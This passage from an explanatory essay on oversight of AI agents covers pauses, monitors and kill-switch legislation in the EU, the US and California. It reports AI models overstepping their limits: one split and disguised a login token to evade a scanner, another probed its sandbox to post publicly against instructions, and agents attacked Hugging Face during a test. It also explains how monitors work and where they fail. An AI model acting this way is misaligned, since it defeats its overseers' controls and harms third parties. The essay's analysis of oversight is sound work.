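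OpenAI turned to pauses after blocking single actions had failed. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that the company was trying out internally. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together while the program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It explained, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

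Each of these steps could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out before running. An overseer should judge such a command by the damage it could have done, so the "low severity" rating seems too lenient.

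OpenAI gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the monitor. It notes that the model didn't always repeat its misbehaviour in the replays, which makes the results harder to interpret. The company made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. On 20 July, it reported no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators connected agents in a cybersecurity evaluation to the attack on Hugging Face. A good record in one deployment may therefore reveal little about agents elsewhere in the same company.

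### When the agent stops by itself

The same model shows how an agent-initiated pause can disappear as agents improve. OpenAI's earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. This left some tasks unfinished, but it also let the user decide what to do next. The pause came from the models' lack of persistence, so nobody had to design it.

The new model often kept trying. In one test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After finding a real improvement, the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the public internet, and then posted its work on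 GitHub.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by a rival company's AI model. The disclosure did little harm and arguably some good, but the override still came too late. To be useful, it had to come before the model posted anything, and the model had spent an hour on a task it should have asked about.

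Designers who want a persistent agent to pause therefore have to train it to do so. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their limits. An agent trained to pause will sometimes stop for an obstacle it could safely have worked around. Many agents asking for help at once can also overwhelm the people who answer, as happened at Waymo during the power cut.

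### What Article 14 requires

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) leaves the choice among these designs mostly to companies. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a welfare benefit. An agent that moves a customer database usually wouldn't count as high-risk.

The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

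- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Article 14 doesn't state how soon an overseer must notice a problem or step in, how likely harm must be before they act, or how many needless overrides are too many. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the company has to work out the timing. That flexibility is reasonable in a law that covers both exam marking and power grids, but a system could have an excellent stop button and still give its overseer no realistic chance to press it in time.

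A half-finished migration is not in a safe state, so the requirement for one is harder to meet than it may seem. A designer would need to specify points where the job can stop safely, or a way to return to the previous state.

Article 26 comes closer to fixing a moment for intervention. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious enough risk. It must also inform the supplier and the authorities "without undue delay". The organisation must therefore act before harm occurs, though it still has to recognise the risk.

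Article 14 is stricter about systems that use faces or other features to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is step-by-step approval for a consequential decision, but the law can't ensure that the second person checks the match as carefully as the first.

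None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

### Who could order a shutdown

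American lawmakers have concentrated on emergencies. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very large AI systems to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the bill as aimed at systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

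Under the bill, if there is evidence of a "credible risk", the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be capable of graded measures, from slowing a system down or disabling one capability to shutting it off. But the Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred.

The Secretary could issue an order under that rule before anyone is hurt. A covered incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, but it also includes a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides an action from a monitor, or obtains its own model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission. Read literally, the definition might cover a model that hides a login token from a scanner. The order would still have to be proportionate, so a small incident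 would not justify shutting everything down.

The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so an identical attack apparently wouldn't trigger the emergency power, as Tom's Hardware points out. A court might disagree, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company are no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still applies.

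The order would take effect quickly. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime, and ignoring the order could lead to penalties of up to $20 million a day. The government would be slower to find out that anything was wrong, since companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted only three. A government order is therefore more likely to end a continuing danger than to prevent a sudden one, which the company would have to catch itself.

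A later Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the decision to companies. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent on 16 September. Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology before imposing such a broad requirement, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected this as another delay. The engineer at step 20 faces a similar choice, since waiting is worthwhile only if the new information will arrive before the harm does.

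In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. On 18 September 2026 he ordered a review of the idea, though CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not require any company to install a switch. The resulting report came out in November. Its main proposals include independent safety testing and a verified way for each company to contain and shut down its models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

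The report would also let state officials order an immediate shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. A developer could challenge the order in court, but it would stay in force unless the court suspended it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is meant for cases where companies refuse to act, and that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

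Under this wording, officials need "compelling evidence" of a risk, not proof that the harm will follow. Solid evidence of a 10% chance of losing control might therefore be enough, although the phrase sounds like a demand for near certainty, which would be too high a threshold for stopping a catastrophe. The lawmakers who turn the recommendations into a bill will have to decide whether they intend the lower threshold.

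| | House bill | Senate bill | California report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on an emergency shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company | State officials |
| When | After a covered incident has occurred | When the company chooses | Before an imminent catastrophe or loss of control |
| Status in late November 2026 | Introduced on 23 July | Fast-track attempt blocked | Recommendations only |

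The House bill was still a proposal, according to its U.S. House of Representatives record, and both federal bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. In California, governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The UK government has rejected a kill-switch amendment.

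### When the shutdown does the harm

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Using the switch could remove a check that stops patients from getting the wrong drug. The operators at Three Mile Island caused damage in a similar way when they cut back a safety system. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the concern that other critical services may depend on the model, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports similar concerns about keeping businesses running.

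These losses belong in C, the loss from a needless override. Suppose a needless shutdown of a widely used model would cost its users $1 billion, and a necessary one would prevent $100 billion of harm. The threshold is then about 1%. If hospitals and banks could switch to a backup, cutting that loss to $100 million, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%, so preparing for a shutdown justifies ordering one sooner.

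The House bill addresses this partly by having the Secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and by including among its graded measures switching to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. California's rule about the least restrictive measure has a similar purpose. Neither helps a hospital with no backup, and an earlier version of the model may have the same fault.

Critics also doubt that a shutdown would work. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", the small program that gives the model its memory and tools. If a company cuts off its model, the harness can switch to another company's model and carry on. Nguyen argues that the only way to guarantee a shutdown is to turn off the whole internet. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND,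 says that shutting down an AI in a single building may be as easy as pulling a plug.

Both can be right, because an overseer usually needs to stop a particular action. If the company revokes the migration agent's access to the database, the deletion can't go ahead, whichever model the harness uses. The specialists IT Brew interviewed recommend such local controls, including a separate identity for each agent and permissions limited to its task. One also suggests login credentials that expire, so that no agent can run forever.

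An expiring credential overrides the agent at a set time, regardless of how the work is going. If it expires at step 22, it could leave the tables half moved even though the agent has done nothing wrong. The company could instead set the credential to expire at a safe stopping point and require the engineer to renew it, making the expiry a scheduled check. Local controls also can't protect outsiders from an agent whose owner doesn't use them.

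### Whether a person can do the job

People who want human approval for consequential acts can point to decisions that computers make about individuals. Herrmann mentions systems that look for welfare fraud and can disadvantage people with certain characteristics, such as dual citizenship. He thinks people must be able to veto such decisions. Similarly, someone must be able to review an AI system's order for new stock and change the quantity before the order goes to a supplier. A reviewer can often take an hour over these decisions without making anything worse.

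For continuous processes, Herrmann prefers occasional intervention. He cites EU guidelines stating that intervening in every decision cycle may be neither possible nor desirable. Partnership on AI favours automated monitors that follow an agent as it works and either halt it or call a person. The organisation admits that such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures.

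Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of work in mind. Approval suits a decision that can wait for a reviewer, while monitoring suits work that can't stop at every step. The migration includes both kinds, so the engineer could approve the deletion and let a monitor watch the copying. Partnership on AI likewise recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check will catch everything.

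Both arrangements depend on people being able to recognise a system's bad decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that they mostly can't. Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some require that officials be free to overrule the computer, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". All of them rely on officials to tell good recommendations from bad ones, but the research Green reviews suggests that people defer to poor advice and often overrule good advice.

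Green's larger complaint is that such rules can make things worse by letting an agency defend a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. The public gets a false sense of security, the official takes the blame, and the agency and the software's maker avoid asking whether anyone should use the algorithm at all. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the law puts the person in that position.

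The experiments considerably support Green's argument. Article 14 relies partly on overseers remaining aware that they may trust a system too much, yet many of Volvo's drivers hit the obstacle despite being warned, and the testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands let most of the dangerous ones through. However, a minority of judges improved on their court's algorithm, and AISI's staff acted quickly once they had an alert. Oversight can work when the overseer has useful information, a clear signal and enough time. Green's evidence also comes mainly from officials weighing recommendations, not from people stopping agents that are visibly out of control.

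Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would delay useful systems as well as bad ones, and good evidence about rare failures is hard to collect. But the agency would have to meet the burden of proof before its overseer has to make any decision.

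California's recommendations only partly address the decision to intervene. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and independent testers would examine the models throughout development and use. But proving that a stop command works doesn't show whether the person on duty would decide to use it. In June, for example, OpenAI's staff could have paused their evaluation but chose not to.
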